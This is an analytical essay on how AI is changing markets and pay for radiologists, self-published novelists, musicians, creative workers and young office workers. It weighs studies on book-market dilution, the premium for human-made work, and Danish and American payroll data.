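Payment can lead radiologists to use software that doesn't improve their results. In 2001 Medicare began paying radiologists $7 extra for each mammogram they read with an early cancer-detection program. By 2010 radiologists were using such programs on about 74% of American mammograms. Yet a study of 430,000 mammograms had found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. A similar fee for scans read by an effective program without a radiologist's signature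 would give hospitals a strong reason to use that program.

The effect on pay would depend on how health plans set fees. Wendie Berg, a breast radiologist, expects "dramatic shifts in compensation" from autonomous AI because many breast radiologists are now paid by volume (Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026)). Suppose a radiologist earns $30 per mammogram and reads 60 easy ones at two minutes each and 40 hard ones at six minutes each, making $3,000 in six hours. If AI takes the easy ones, the radiologist can read 60 hard ones in the same time and makes $1,800. The work is more expert on average, but pay falls by 40% unless the fee rises to $50.

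The number of jobs at risk depends on the size of the current shortage. If Britain lacks 32% of the radiologists it needs, and reading takes 48% of their time, software would have to take over about two-thirds of all reading before there were too many radiologists. The American gap of roughly 4% would close after software took over about a tenth of reading. Cheaper and faster reports would lead doctors to order more scans, which would delay a surplus, but technologists have to operate the scanners. O'Donnell and Jones (2026) report in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area already has about 600 fewer imaging technologists than a labor market its size would normally have. If technologists became the bottleneck, some of the raises now going to radiologists could go to them instead.

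## Self-published novels: more books, less revenue for each

Nobody needs a license to write a novel, so novelists lack the legal protection that radiologists have. AI can now draft a book at almost no cost, and anyone can put it on sale through Amazon's self-publishing service. Romance, fantasy and crime fiction are especially exposed to this competition because their readers want a steady supply of new books with familiar plots.

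Cheap writing can dilute a market, meaning that the number of products grows faster than revenue and the average seller earns less. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, looked for dilution in a random sample of 14,419 self-published genre novels that came out on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. One of the five largest publishers gave them daily sales records through June 2026. They ran the full text of every book through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and sorted the books by the share of passages it flagged. None of the books carried a notice about AI. The table covers advance orders and the first 90 days on sale.

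| Share of text flagged as AI | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue | Share of the top 5% of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| More than 25% ("substantial") | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

The average book with substantial AI text earned about half as much as the average book with none. But the share of such books among all copies sold in a quarter rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. The 25% cutoff for substantial AI text is arbitrary, but the result is similar with a stricter one. Books with more than half their text flagged as AI were 15% of titles and earned 7.1% of revenue.

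### Dividing a fixed pool

Dilution is easiest to see in Kindle Unlimited, an Amazon service whose subscribers pay a monthly fee to borrow as many of its books as they like. Amazon pays the authors from a shared fund, according to how many pages subscribers read. A new book's share of the fund reduces what the other books earn, unless the new book attracts subscribers or Amazon adds money.

Suppose the fund pays out $10,000 a month and 100 equally popular human-written novels earn $100 each. Then AI-written novels arrive, and each is read a quarter as much as a human-written one.

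| AI-written novels | Monthly fund | Each human-written novel earns | Each AI-written novel earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $100 | – | $100 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $80 | $20 | $50 |
| 400 | $10,000 | $50 | $12.50 | $20 |
| 400 | $20,000 | $100 | $25 | $40 |

With 100 AI novels, average revenue per novel falls by half, but a human-written novel loses only 20%. The rest of the fall comes from adding poor sellers to the average. With 400, the AI novels receive half the fund, even though readers like each of them much less. In the last row, the AI novels bring in enough subscribers to double the fund, so human authors lose nothing, yet the average is still 60% lower than at the start. A falling average therefore doesn't prove that anyone has lost income, and the earnings of human-written books are a better test.

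Outside subscriptions, a wider choice may lead readers to spend somewhat more. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, models a platform where

revenue per item = (readers / items)^α

and α is between 0 and 1. The closer α is to 1, the more the market behaves like a fixed pool. If α is 0.5 and the number of items triples while the number of readers stays the same, total revenue rises by 73% and revenue per item falls by 42%. AI in this model produces the same mix of subjects whoever uses it, so it overcrowds some and leaves others short of material. Chaimanowong calculates that a platform could raise its own profit by sharing more revenue with some creators, which would encourage valuable handmade work without any need to detect AI.

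### How far has revenue per book fallen?

Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the sample's quarterly revenue rose 8.9-fold, but the number of books selling at least one copy rose 19.2-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by 54%. Copies sold grew 7.3-fold, so the average price of a copy rose by about 22%. Authors earned less per book because the average book sold fewer copies.

These figures overstate dilution because the sample contains no books from before 2023. It grows from about 380 new books in the first quarter to more than 14,000, many of them two or three years old. If 100 novels came out every quarter and each one's revenue halved every quarter, then after 13 quarters there would be 13 times as many books on sale but only twice the revenue. Revenue per book would have fallen by 85% without any AI or any increase in releases.

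Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid this problem by also comparing what books earned from advance orders and in their first 90 days. Revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genres, and in seven of the eight among books with no AI text. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, grouped as one genre, where AI text appeared last and was least common. Revenue per book with no AI text rose 35% there.

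This is the best evidence that AI books take income from human authors, but it has weaknesses. Revenue per book rose in 2024, when AI text was already spreading, and fell only afterwards. The contrast with fantasy and horror rests on one group of genres, and a change in readers' tastes could also explain that contrast.

Two other comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. In the genres and months with the least AI, books with no AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places in the sample, compared with 63% where AI was most common. Some of that drop would occur even if AI had no effect on anyone's sales, because AI books made up a larger share of the books that could rank. Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that the lead in sales share that books with no AI text held over books with substantial AI text was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres with many Kindle Unlimited titles. A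 shared pool would produce this pattern, but so would subscribers being more willing to try an unknown author when it costs them nothing extra. The comparison also covers only a handful of genres.

In its developer's tests, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts as AI-generated. If that rate applied to each passage of a 200-passage novel, about 8% of entirely human novels would have at least one flagged passage and would count as containing AI text. These errors would make it harder to separate books with no AI text from those with a little, but would hardly affect the group with more than 25%.

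AI text that the program misses is a more serious problem. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of reader reviews, warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how someone produced the text. If authors became better at disguising AI writing between 2023 and 2025, the program would classify more AI books as human, and the average revenue of "human" books would fall even if no human author lost a sale. The effect is probably modest. If a tenth of the "human" books were disguised AI novels earning half as much as the others, the average would fall by 5%.

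The revenue figures also differ from authors' incomes. Chakrabarty and colleagues multiplied copies by price without subtracting Amazon's commission, and their data do not separate purchases from reading by subscribers.

### Cheap production is not wide reach

In Rosen's model of superstar markets, the best sellers pull ahead because they can reach more customers, as television stars did. Self-published fiction also has a few very large sellers, but AI has not given any novelist a bigger audience, since self-published authors could already reach every Kindle owner long before ChatGPT. AI has made it less work to write another book, which mainly adds rivals.

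In the example of the ten towns, recordings let the best singer take every listener from the other nine. Cheap production has an effect more like that of a hundred new singers with passable voices arriving in the towns. Even the best singer then loses some listeners, unless people care so much about quality that they ignore the newcomers. Novelists are in a similar position to the forty judges of the $100 report, who each earn less because so many people can supply the same thing.

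Readers still favor human-written books among the best sellers. Books with no AI text make up 63% of the sample and 73% of its top 5% of sellers. However, these figures count books, so they can't show whether the top sellers' share of all revenue has grown, as it would with a superstar effect.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tracked the 25 best-ranked sampled books in each genre. Among books with no AI text, the share that stayed on these lists from one quarter to the next fell to about 28%, then recovered unevenly to about 62%. By the end, 31% of new entrants had substantial AI text. Some of the turnover has nothing to do with AI. The first quarter's sample had only about 380 books for 200 places, so getting in was easy, and staying on the lists became harder as thousands more books arrived.

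AI has allowed some authors to publish far more. Of 824 author names with at least one substantially AI-written book, 385 later released others, and 287 of those 385 names raised their monthly output. The most productive quarter of the 385 published about 60% of the group's later AI books, and a few names published dozens of books a year. An author who uses the name Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per novel. Pen names make production look less concentrated than it is, because Chakrabarty and colleagues had to count each name as a separate author.

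The largest sums came from hits. The author name with the highest revenue from AI books took in $1.7 million within a year from only eight titles, and the best-earning book made $643,000 on 80,431 copies. Wide reach made these sales possible, as it does for human-written bestsellers.

The top-earning AI books reused more language from earlier books than top-earning books with no AI text did. Chakrabarty and colleagues searched for expressions of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. These expressions made up 45% of the text in the 50 top-earning AI books, 38% in the top 50 with no AI text, and 19% in novels that had won or been shortlisted for literary awards. The measure can't establish that a program copied any particular book. It is still relevant to copyright suits against AI companies, because the judge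 in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) wrote that market dilution could decide such cases but that the plaintiffs had offered no evidence of it.

### More choice for readers

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found less harm to authors in a broader sample that covered e-books of every kind on Amazon, including those from traditional publishers. New releases rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Travel books grew ninefold. They ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books through Pangram and estimated that the share containing AI text rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than 60% during 2025.

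Amazon said its own figures do not show that releases tripled, but it would not share them, according to the data site FlowingData. ISBN counts are a poor check, because many self-published authors never apply for an ISBN.

Reimers and Waldfogel measured a book's popularity by its number of reader ratings, which closely tracks sales. AI books received 61% fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month. Most of the gap arises because less successful authors are more likely to use AI. When they compared books by the same author, only 35% to 40% of the gap remained. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025, apparently because the technology improved.

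Authors who were publishing before 2023 have since released more books, and the latest version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, adds that their output without AI has held steady. This is compatible with lower pay, since authors who earn less per book may write more books. But Reimers and Waldfogel also found that human-written books attract about as many ratings as before, which is hard to reconcile with widespread losses. Steady ratings and lower pay can both be true if the losses are mainly in self-published genre fiction, where AI novels compete most directly with human ones. The case for dilution is fairly strong for self-published genre fiction but weak for books in general.

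Readers gain a little from the wider choice. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay, by 0.44% in 2023, 3.26% in 2024 and 7.23% in 2025. The 2025 estimate ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how readily readers swap one book for another. The first version of their paper, written before they had tested any books for AI text, put the possible long-run gain at 25% to 50%. The gain is small for a tripling of releases because most AI books find almost no readers. Among the 200 most popular new releases in each category every month, the additional titles made no measurable difference.

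### AI songs that few people play

Music streaming has taken in even more AI products, with much less effect on sales. Deezer, a French streaming service, checks uploads for songs that AI generated entirely. In April 2025 it estimated that they made up about 18% of daily uploads, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. By July 2026 they were more than half (Belfiore 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*), and by October nearly 90,000 arrived each day (송 2026, *Deezer, 하루 9만 곡 밀려드는 AI 음악 검색서 지운다*). These songs account for only 1% to 3% of listening.

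Most of that listening is fake. Streaming services pay royalties from a limited pool, so fraudsters upload songs and have bots play them to collect a share. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that up to 85% of AI music streams on Deezer were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of all streams. If so, people's listening to AI songs could be less than half a percent of all streams. Deezer does not pay for streams it identifies as fraudulent. If it did, and paid equally for every stream, AI songs could take up to 3% of royalties from other musicians.

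Deezer's policies may explain why AI has a much smaller share of listening than of novel sales. The service keeps fully AI-generated songs out of recommendations, playlists and charts, and will soon let users remove them from search results, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand for* (2026). Amazon makes authors report AI-generated text but does not tell buyers. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, credits its measures with keeping "payment dilution" to a minimum (NE Herald's *shocking shift 44 pct of tracks on deezer are ai generated*), but nobody has compared Deezer with a similar service without these rules. Listeners also replay old favorites, whereas readers of romance and crime novels keep looking for new books.

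The figures for music also leave out songs made partly with AI, which are harder to detect, while those for novels include books that are only a quarter AI-written. Many people listen to AI songs without knowing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users think their playlists contain no fully AI-generated songs, but that 57% have at least one, according to Deezer's data.

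## Human-made prints and coffee shops: is there a premium for human work?

Novelists and musicians would have less to fear from AI if customers paid extra for work by a person. The University of Chicago economist Alex Imas (2026), in *What will be scarce*, expects many customers to do so. In Imas's account, AI will make automated goods cheap, and households will spend much of the money they save in the "relational sector", where customers pay partly for the person doing the work. The sector includes handmade clothes, live music, teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and restaurants.

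If Imas is right, premiumization could employ millions of people. He does not claim that it would preserve labor's current share of national income, which may shrink even as the relational sector grows. He is also less hopeful about poorer countries, whose economies rely on making cheap goods for richer ones.

### Cheaper goods and richer households

In 1900 about 40% of American workers farmed, and today fewer than 2% do. Farms now produce far more food, but people can eat only so much. As food got cheaper, they spent the savings on factory goods and later on services, and workers moved into those industries. Imas expects AI to change much of today's economy the way machinery changed farming.

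Two separate effects shift spending toward human services. Suppose a household spends $30,000 a year on things that machines can make and $20,000 on human services, so services take 40% of its budget. AI then halves the price of the machine-made things. If the household buys the same things as before, it now spends $15,000 on machine-made things and $20,000 on services, so services take 57% of the total. The Baumol effect works through this price effect, which would be weaker if the household replaced some services with the cheaper goods.

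The household also has $15,000 left over. If it divides this money in the same proportions, services stay at 57% of its budget. If being richer leads it to spend $12,000 of the $15,000 on services, their share rises to 64%. This further rise is the income effect.

The price effect is larger in this example, but income effects explain more than 75% of past shifts in spending and work between sectors, according to estimates in a 2021 paper by the economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that Imas relies on. Human services could therefore grow even if AI cut their costs as fast as it cut the cost of goods.

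However, that paper divides the economy into farming, manufacturing and services, and services include call centers and banking as well as nursing. The estimate is good evidence that richer people want more services, but much weaker evidence that they want a person to provide them.

Household budgets give more direct evidence. In 2022 the highest-earning fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the lowest-earning fifth, and the gap was larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. The economist Joachim Hubmer found that richer households also spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive products. But a product can be labor-intensive because nobody has automated it yet, so this spending may not reflect a preference for human work. Rich families who hire accountants, for example, may care more about getting a correct tax return than about having a person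 prepare it.

### The Starbucks anecdote

Imas opens with Starbucks, which sells a product that is easy to automate. The company tried to run its shops with fewer workers and more machines, then decided this was a mistake. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded more customers to stay. Starbucks is now hiring more baristas per store.

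This is one company's account of its own decision. Starbucks changed the seats, cups and staffing together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the baristas, and customers may have liked shorter lines as much as friendlier service. Starbucks says it will still expand AI where it helps employees and customers and drop it elsewhere, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope*.

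Many people can learn a barista's job, so a coffee chain can meet growing demand for human service by hiring more baristas at roughly the old wage.

### Paying for what others cannot have

Imas adds a psychological reason why demand for human work should keep growing. Drawing on the philosopher René Girard, he argues that people want some things partly because other people want them and can't have them. Hunger ends after a meal, but this desire has no such limit.

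He tested this with the economist Kristof Madarasz. Participants would pay roughly twice as much for the same product after learning that some of the group, chosen at random, would have no chance to get it. Participants were anonymous, so they could not show off, and because chance decided who missed out, they could not infer anything about the product's quality from the exclusion.

The experiment shows a premium for exclusivity, which differs from a premium for human work because a factory could also earn it by making only a few copies of something. Imas connects exclusivity to human work through an experiment with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for printed artworks. The descriptions varied how much AI had contributed and whether the print was the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made art and 21% to that of AI-made art. Imas thinks buyers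 see anything made with AI as reproducible, however few copies exist.

Suppose both kinds of print would sell for $20 when there are many copies. The only copy of a human-made print would then sell for $28.80 (44% more) and the only copy of an AI-made print for $24.20 (21% more), so the human artist would earn 19% more than the AI-made print brings in. The two percentages alone don't establish that 19% premium, because each compares the price of a single copy with the price of the same kind of print when there are many. They also suggest that most of the human artist's advantage disappears once the print is one of many.

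Imas extends the argument from prints to nurses, teachers and childcare workers. An hour of a teacher's attention is exclusive in the sense that no other pupil can have it. But parents probably don't value a good teacher more because other children go without one, so we can learn little from the experiments about how much people would pay for care or teaching.

### Lower ratings, similar payments

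People who learn that AI made something usually rate it lower. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports that this penalty for creative writing persisted across many kinds of text and despite several attempts to remove it. In experiments by Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar, summarized by Columbia Business School, people put the monetary value of art labeled as AI-made 62% below that of art labeled as human-made. In a survey of 70 people, mostly students, in *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2024), 72.9% said they would pay more for human-made work.

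People can say they prefer human work without giving up anything for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, compared what people said with what they did. They had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the American author Jason Brown and gave it to 654 Americans. Half learned that AI had written it, and the other half believed that Brown had. Halfway through the story, the economists asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend typing out text for it. A random draw then set the price, and readers whose offer was too low did not get the ending, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

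Readers rated the AI-labeled story 0.28 standard deviations lower. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 61% of readers who thought a human wrote the story rated it above the AI group's average. Yet the two groups spent about the same time reading, and their offers differed by only 0.2 cents and a few seconds of typing. More than a third of the participants said they would pay more for human writing, mostly because they found it more meaningful, but they too offered the same amount under either label.

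The experiment may have missed a small premium. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more, so a rating gap of 0.28 standard deviations would predict a difference of about 1.3 cents on an average offer of about 18 cents. Abel and Johnson could rule out only differences in offers above 0.18 standard deviations, which is probably more than 1.3 cents. Their result is strong evidence against a large premium, but not against one of 5% or so.

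Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, ran a larger test with 1,025 people and a market for simple computer games. Amateurs and creative professionals designed games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. For comparison, another AI model wrote instructions for the same agent. Buyers said how much they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a new game for at least a minute instead of the plain game the designer had started from.

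In the first round, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for games designed by AI alone and 37 cents for games designed by amateurs. Professionals' games drew higher offers than the amateurs' but lower offers than the AI's, even though the human designers could test and revise their games and the AI had only one attempt. The professionals had expected offers for their games to be 17 cents higher than for the AI's.

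Telling buyers who had designed a game made no detectable difference. The AI's lead was 6.8 cents when they did not know and 6.0 cents when they did. Buyers offered no more even after learning that the human designer would receive the money. Without labels, they thought an AI game was as likely as a human one to have been made by a person.

The human label in this market was weak because AI wrote all the code, so buyers could pay for a person's ideas but not for hours of skilled work. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their results to apply to the creative work that supports many mid-level jobs. They are less sure about music and books, where buyers often follow particular people, and they think familiarity between buyer and maker might create a preference that a label cannot.

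Music offers some support for that view. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) found in experiments from 2024 that listeners liked AI songs better than human ones. When listeners knew that AI had made a song, they were less willing to pay for it or hear it again. The drop came mainly from pop listeners. In a separate experiment with electronic dance music, the label did not lower ratings. This may be because pop fans care more about the singer, while dance music is often anonymous.

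Auctions of pictures have also failed to show a clear premium. Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024), in *Valuing AI Art*, set out to sell human and AI pictures in a laboratory, choosing ones whose origin people could not guess. The resulting paper is titled *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*.

All these purchases were small and private, and the makers were mostly strangers to the buyers. Abel and Johnson note that people might pay a premium in public to show others what they value. But evidence from real markets isn't encouraging for a human premium either. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) reports that total sales rose and human creators lost ground when AI pictures arrived on a popular image marketplace. On the freelance site Upwork, freelancers with the best records lost more work than others after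 ChatGPT appeared, although premiumization should have protected them.

### Medieval lords and modern billionaires

Imas suggests looking at how billionaires live today to judge what others will want once they are richer. Billionaires buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food, and spend much of their time trying to get other people's attention.

The economist Philip Trammell thinks this comparison is misleading. Rich people have spent more than poor people on human work since the Dark Ages, and the average person is now hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet live performers receive almost none of today's spending. He thinks this is because inventors kept creating new things to buy that did not need a person. Someone who predicted the modern middle class's habits from a medieval lord's would have expected every household to employ musicians, without foreseeing recorded music.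 AI could speed up such inventions, so tomorrow's middle class may spend a smaller share on human work than today's billionaires do.

Imas replies that performers are too narrow a category. Education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, and he expects the human side of this work to become more important as machines take over the routine parts. He also explains the decline of craftsmen differently. In his view, most households used to be so short of money that they were bound to choose a cheap machine-made shirt, but once everyone can afford the shirt, they can start to care who made it.

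The figure of 50 million counts entire jobs, including tasks that patients and pupils would happily leave to a machine. Much of the growth in spending on these services also comes from people living and studying longer, which can happen without any preference for human company. Still, Trammell's example of performers is extreme, because a recording can replace a concert much more easily than any existing technology can replace a childcare worker. The most useful test would offer people a human teacher or nurse and an equally good machine at the same price. The experiments with stories, games and songs are tests of this kind, but for products whose buyers never meet the maker.

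Even customers who strongly prefer human work need money to buy it. Imas has warned that if AI replaced most workers quickly, the owners of machines might already have all they wanted while everyone else could not afford to buy. He told Lichtenberg that whether the hopeful version comes true would depend largely on how fast the change happens.

### Proving that a person did the work

Buyers who want human work need a way to recognize it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analyzed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures came from a person or AI. The median participant got 60% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

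Participants judged their own favorite picture to be human-made 77% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures human-made only 55% of the time. At every level of enthusiasm for AI art, between a third and two-fifths of participants had an AI-made favorite that they believed a person had made. The test does not show whether liking a picture led people to think it was human-made or the other way around. Either way, a seller who hides the use of AI could collect a premium meant for human artists, as sellers of undisclosed AI novels may already be doing.

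Horton told Columbia Business School that he is waiting for a "Verified Human Content" label, and suggests that a museum could have an artist paint in its lobby and then sell the painting. Students in the survey by Sultana and colleagues most often named videos of the artist at work as a sign of human effort. But AI can generate videos too, and even an accurate label may mislead buyers, because some people now pay artists to copy AI pictures by hand. These copies are handmade, but the artist did not come up with the image. TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art* calls this practice "human washing".

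In Horton's experiments, labeling a picture as human-made raised its value only when people saw it beside AI art. Artists may therefore gain from the spread of AI pictures, as long as buyers can tell which pictures are human-made. Teachers and nurses who work in person have less need to prove they are human, since their students and patients can see them.

### Many carers or a few famous makers

A premium for human work can create jobs, raise pay or make a few people rich, depending on who can supply what buyers want. Suppose that 1,000 households in a town each spend an extra $2,000 a year on human work, or $2 million in total, and that the town has 50 fully booked tutors who earn $50,000 each.

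| What households want | Who can supply it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More tutoring | Anyone willing to learn the job | 40 new tutors at $50,000, with no raise for the others |
| More tutoring | Only the 50 present tutors | Each tutor earns $90,000 for the same number of lessons |
| One-of-a-kind prints | Two famous artists | Each artist earns an extra $1 million |

Imas's prediction about employment depends on the first case. Someone who becomes a tutor after losing an office job may be glad of the work, but earns no more than the other tutors and may have taken a pay cut. In the second case, licensing or long training restricts supply, so the new demand raises pay, as it did for American radiologists, and families pay more without getting more lessons.

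The prints create a superstar market because buyers want work by a particular artist, and equally skilled strangers can't meet that demand. The exclusivity premium also limits how many artists can benefit, since owning a unique handmade print would no longer set anyone apart if every home had one. Carers and tutors are unlikely to become superstars in this way because each can serve only a few people at once.

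Many teachers and nurses also work for an employer, and taxpayers or insurers pay for much of what they do, so a patient who wants more of a nurse's time can't simply buy it. Governments and health plans would have to put some of the savings from cheap goods into larger staffs or higher wages. British hospitals already go without radiologists they need because they lack the money to hire them.

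## Payrolls in Denmark and the United States: has pay moved yet?

Experiments with support agents and programmers measure how much more people produce with AI, but not whether employers pay them more for it. The share of a productivity gain that reaches wages is called pass-through. If a worker produces 10% more and gets a 3% raise, pass-through is 30%. Without pass-through, there are no raises for the Baumol effect to spread to other jobs. Payroll and tax records are the best place to look for pass-through.

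### Danish workers who use chatbots

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links Danish surveys about AI chatbots to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation. The surveys covered 11 occupations that chatbots can help with, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the latest round, in late 2024.

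Chatbots were already common by then. About 43% of employers encouraged their use and only 6% banned them. When employers encouraged chatbots, supplied their own version and trained their staff, 93% of workers had used one at work, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day.

The average user saved much less, about 3% of working time, according to *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the 2025 version of Humlum and Vestergaard's study. The paper estimates that only 3% to 7% of that gain had reached workers' earnings. For someone who earns $50,000 a year, that is a raise of $45 to $105.

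Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on users' earnings, hours or hourly wages two years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and their estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Chatbot users earn more than similar colleagues in the same occupation, by about 9% where the employer encourages chatbots and 4% where it does not, but they already earned more before ChatGPT came out. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how the two groups' pay changed after its release.

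If users save 3% of their time, as much as two-thirds of the gain could have reached their pay without exceeding that limit. Heavy users are a better test because someone who saves one hour in eight can do about 14% more work. Yet people who reported saving over an hour a day had no extra pay growth, and neither did daily users. Marketing staff and software developers, who have more room to negotiate their own pay, did no better than teachers, whose pay depends on collective agreements.

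People may overestimate the time they save, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did. But 85% of users said they put the saved time into other tasks, so employers probably got some extra work. Some workers may also accept unchanged pay because chatbots make their jobs easier or more interesting. Rigid pay scales can't fully explain the unchanged pay, since individual earnings vary widely from year to year even among similar workers.

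However, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to move into a new occupation, especially IT support and office work, which need no formal qualification. Earnings of users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. But people often change jobs for better pay, with or without AI, and most of the comparison group had not changed occupation, so the 12-point gap is a poor estimate of the effect of chatbots on their earnings. Too few users moved to affect the average.

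### Fewer young workers on American payrolls

American payroll data show a much clearer change, but in hiring rather than pay. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated in August 2026, follows between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month in records from the payroll company ADP. The economists sort occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

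Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The 16% in an earlier version came from a different calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm.

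Older workers show no such gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Young workers lost the most ground in occupations where people mainly have AI do tasks for them, rather than those where people mainly use it to improve their own work.

Employers made the reduction by hiring fewer people. Young workers in exposed occupations actually left their employers less often than before.

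Base pay changed little. After adjusting for inflation, young recruits' starting salaries were not clearly related to AI exposure. Among people who stayed with one employer, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. The records leave out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which are largest in some of the most exposed occupations, so any cuts to those would not appear in the data.

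### How steady wages hide a fall in demand

An employer that needs fewer people can stop recruiting long before it cuts anyone's salary. Suppose a firm has 80 experienced employees earning $60,000 and 20 recruits earning $40,000. Each year the recruits move up, 20 experienced people leave, and the firm hires another 20. Then AI takes over most of the recruits' work, and the firm hires only five.

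| | Before | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced employees | 80 | 80 |
| Recruits | 20 | 5 |
| Average pay | $56,000 | about $58,800 |
| Total pay | $5.6 million | $5.0 million |

Average pay rises by 5%, although no job pays more than before and the firm spends 11% less on wages. The firm's records don't include the 15 people it did not hire. Economists who looked only at average pay would conclude that demand for these workers had risen.

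If salaries were flexible, the firm might have kept hiring 20 recruits at a lower wage. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think slow-moving wages could explain their results. They also suggest that AI may be raising pay in some jobs, as software did for bookkeepers, and lowering it in others, as software did for stock clerks, so that the average hardly changes.

Three Bank of Canada economists, Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, model what happens when wages cannot fall at first. Their economy has two sectors, only one of which adopts AI, and each sector produces

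output = (Z × K / α)^α × (A × L / (1 − α))^(1 − α)

K is machinery, L is labor, Z and A are their productivities, and α is the share of tasks that machines do. AI can make workers faster at their existing tasks (augmentation), which raises A, or move tasks from workers to machines (automation), which raises α.

Augmentation can reduce employment because output depends on A times L. If A rises by 10% and the firm sells no more than before, it needs 9% fewer workers. Lower costs should let it cut prices and sell more, but prices adjust slowly in the model, so sales don't grow enough to keep everyone busy. Since wages can't fall, some workers become unemployed.

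A central bank can restore full employment by cutting interest rates by 1.48 percentage points after augmentation, or by 3.34 points after automation that raises output by the same amount. Cheaper borrowing also increases spending in the sector without AI, which has no spare workers, so prices there rise. This resembles cost disease, but prices rise because of extra spending rather than competition from a better-paid industry.

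Wages are rigid only in the model's first period. If US wages are also rigid only at first, pay in exposed jobs should eventually fall behind. Inflation makes this easier, because employers can cut real pay by leaving salaries unchanged.

### Is AI the cause of the hiring gap?

Interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and could have reduced hiring on their own. The pandemic, remote work and changes in education are other possible causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing young workers' employment growth in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, in firms they could follow from 2018.

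| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates seem to explain little of the hiring gap. Construction is the industry most sensitive to rising rates, and it has little exposure to AI. The measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss effects on office jobs. But the hiring gap also kept widening after rates peaked.

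Controlling for education changes the estimate much more, but it is unclear how to interpret the change. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, this control removes part of AI's own effect. If the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared, the larger estimate, made without this control, includes an effect that AI didn't cause. The two explanations are hard to separate with these data because no occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI has more than 35% graduates.

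Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic boom, and this reversal was complete by late 2022. The other 17 came later, which fits AI better than a return to normal, though other lasting changes for young workers could have had the same effect.

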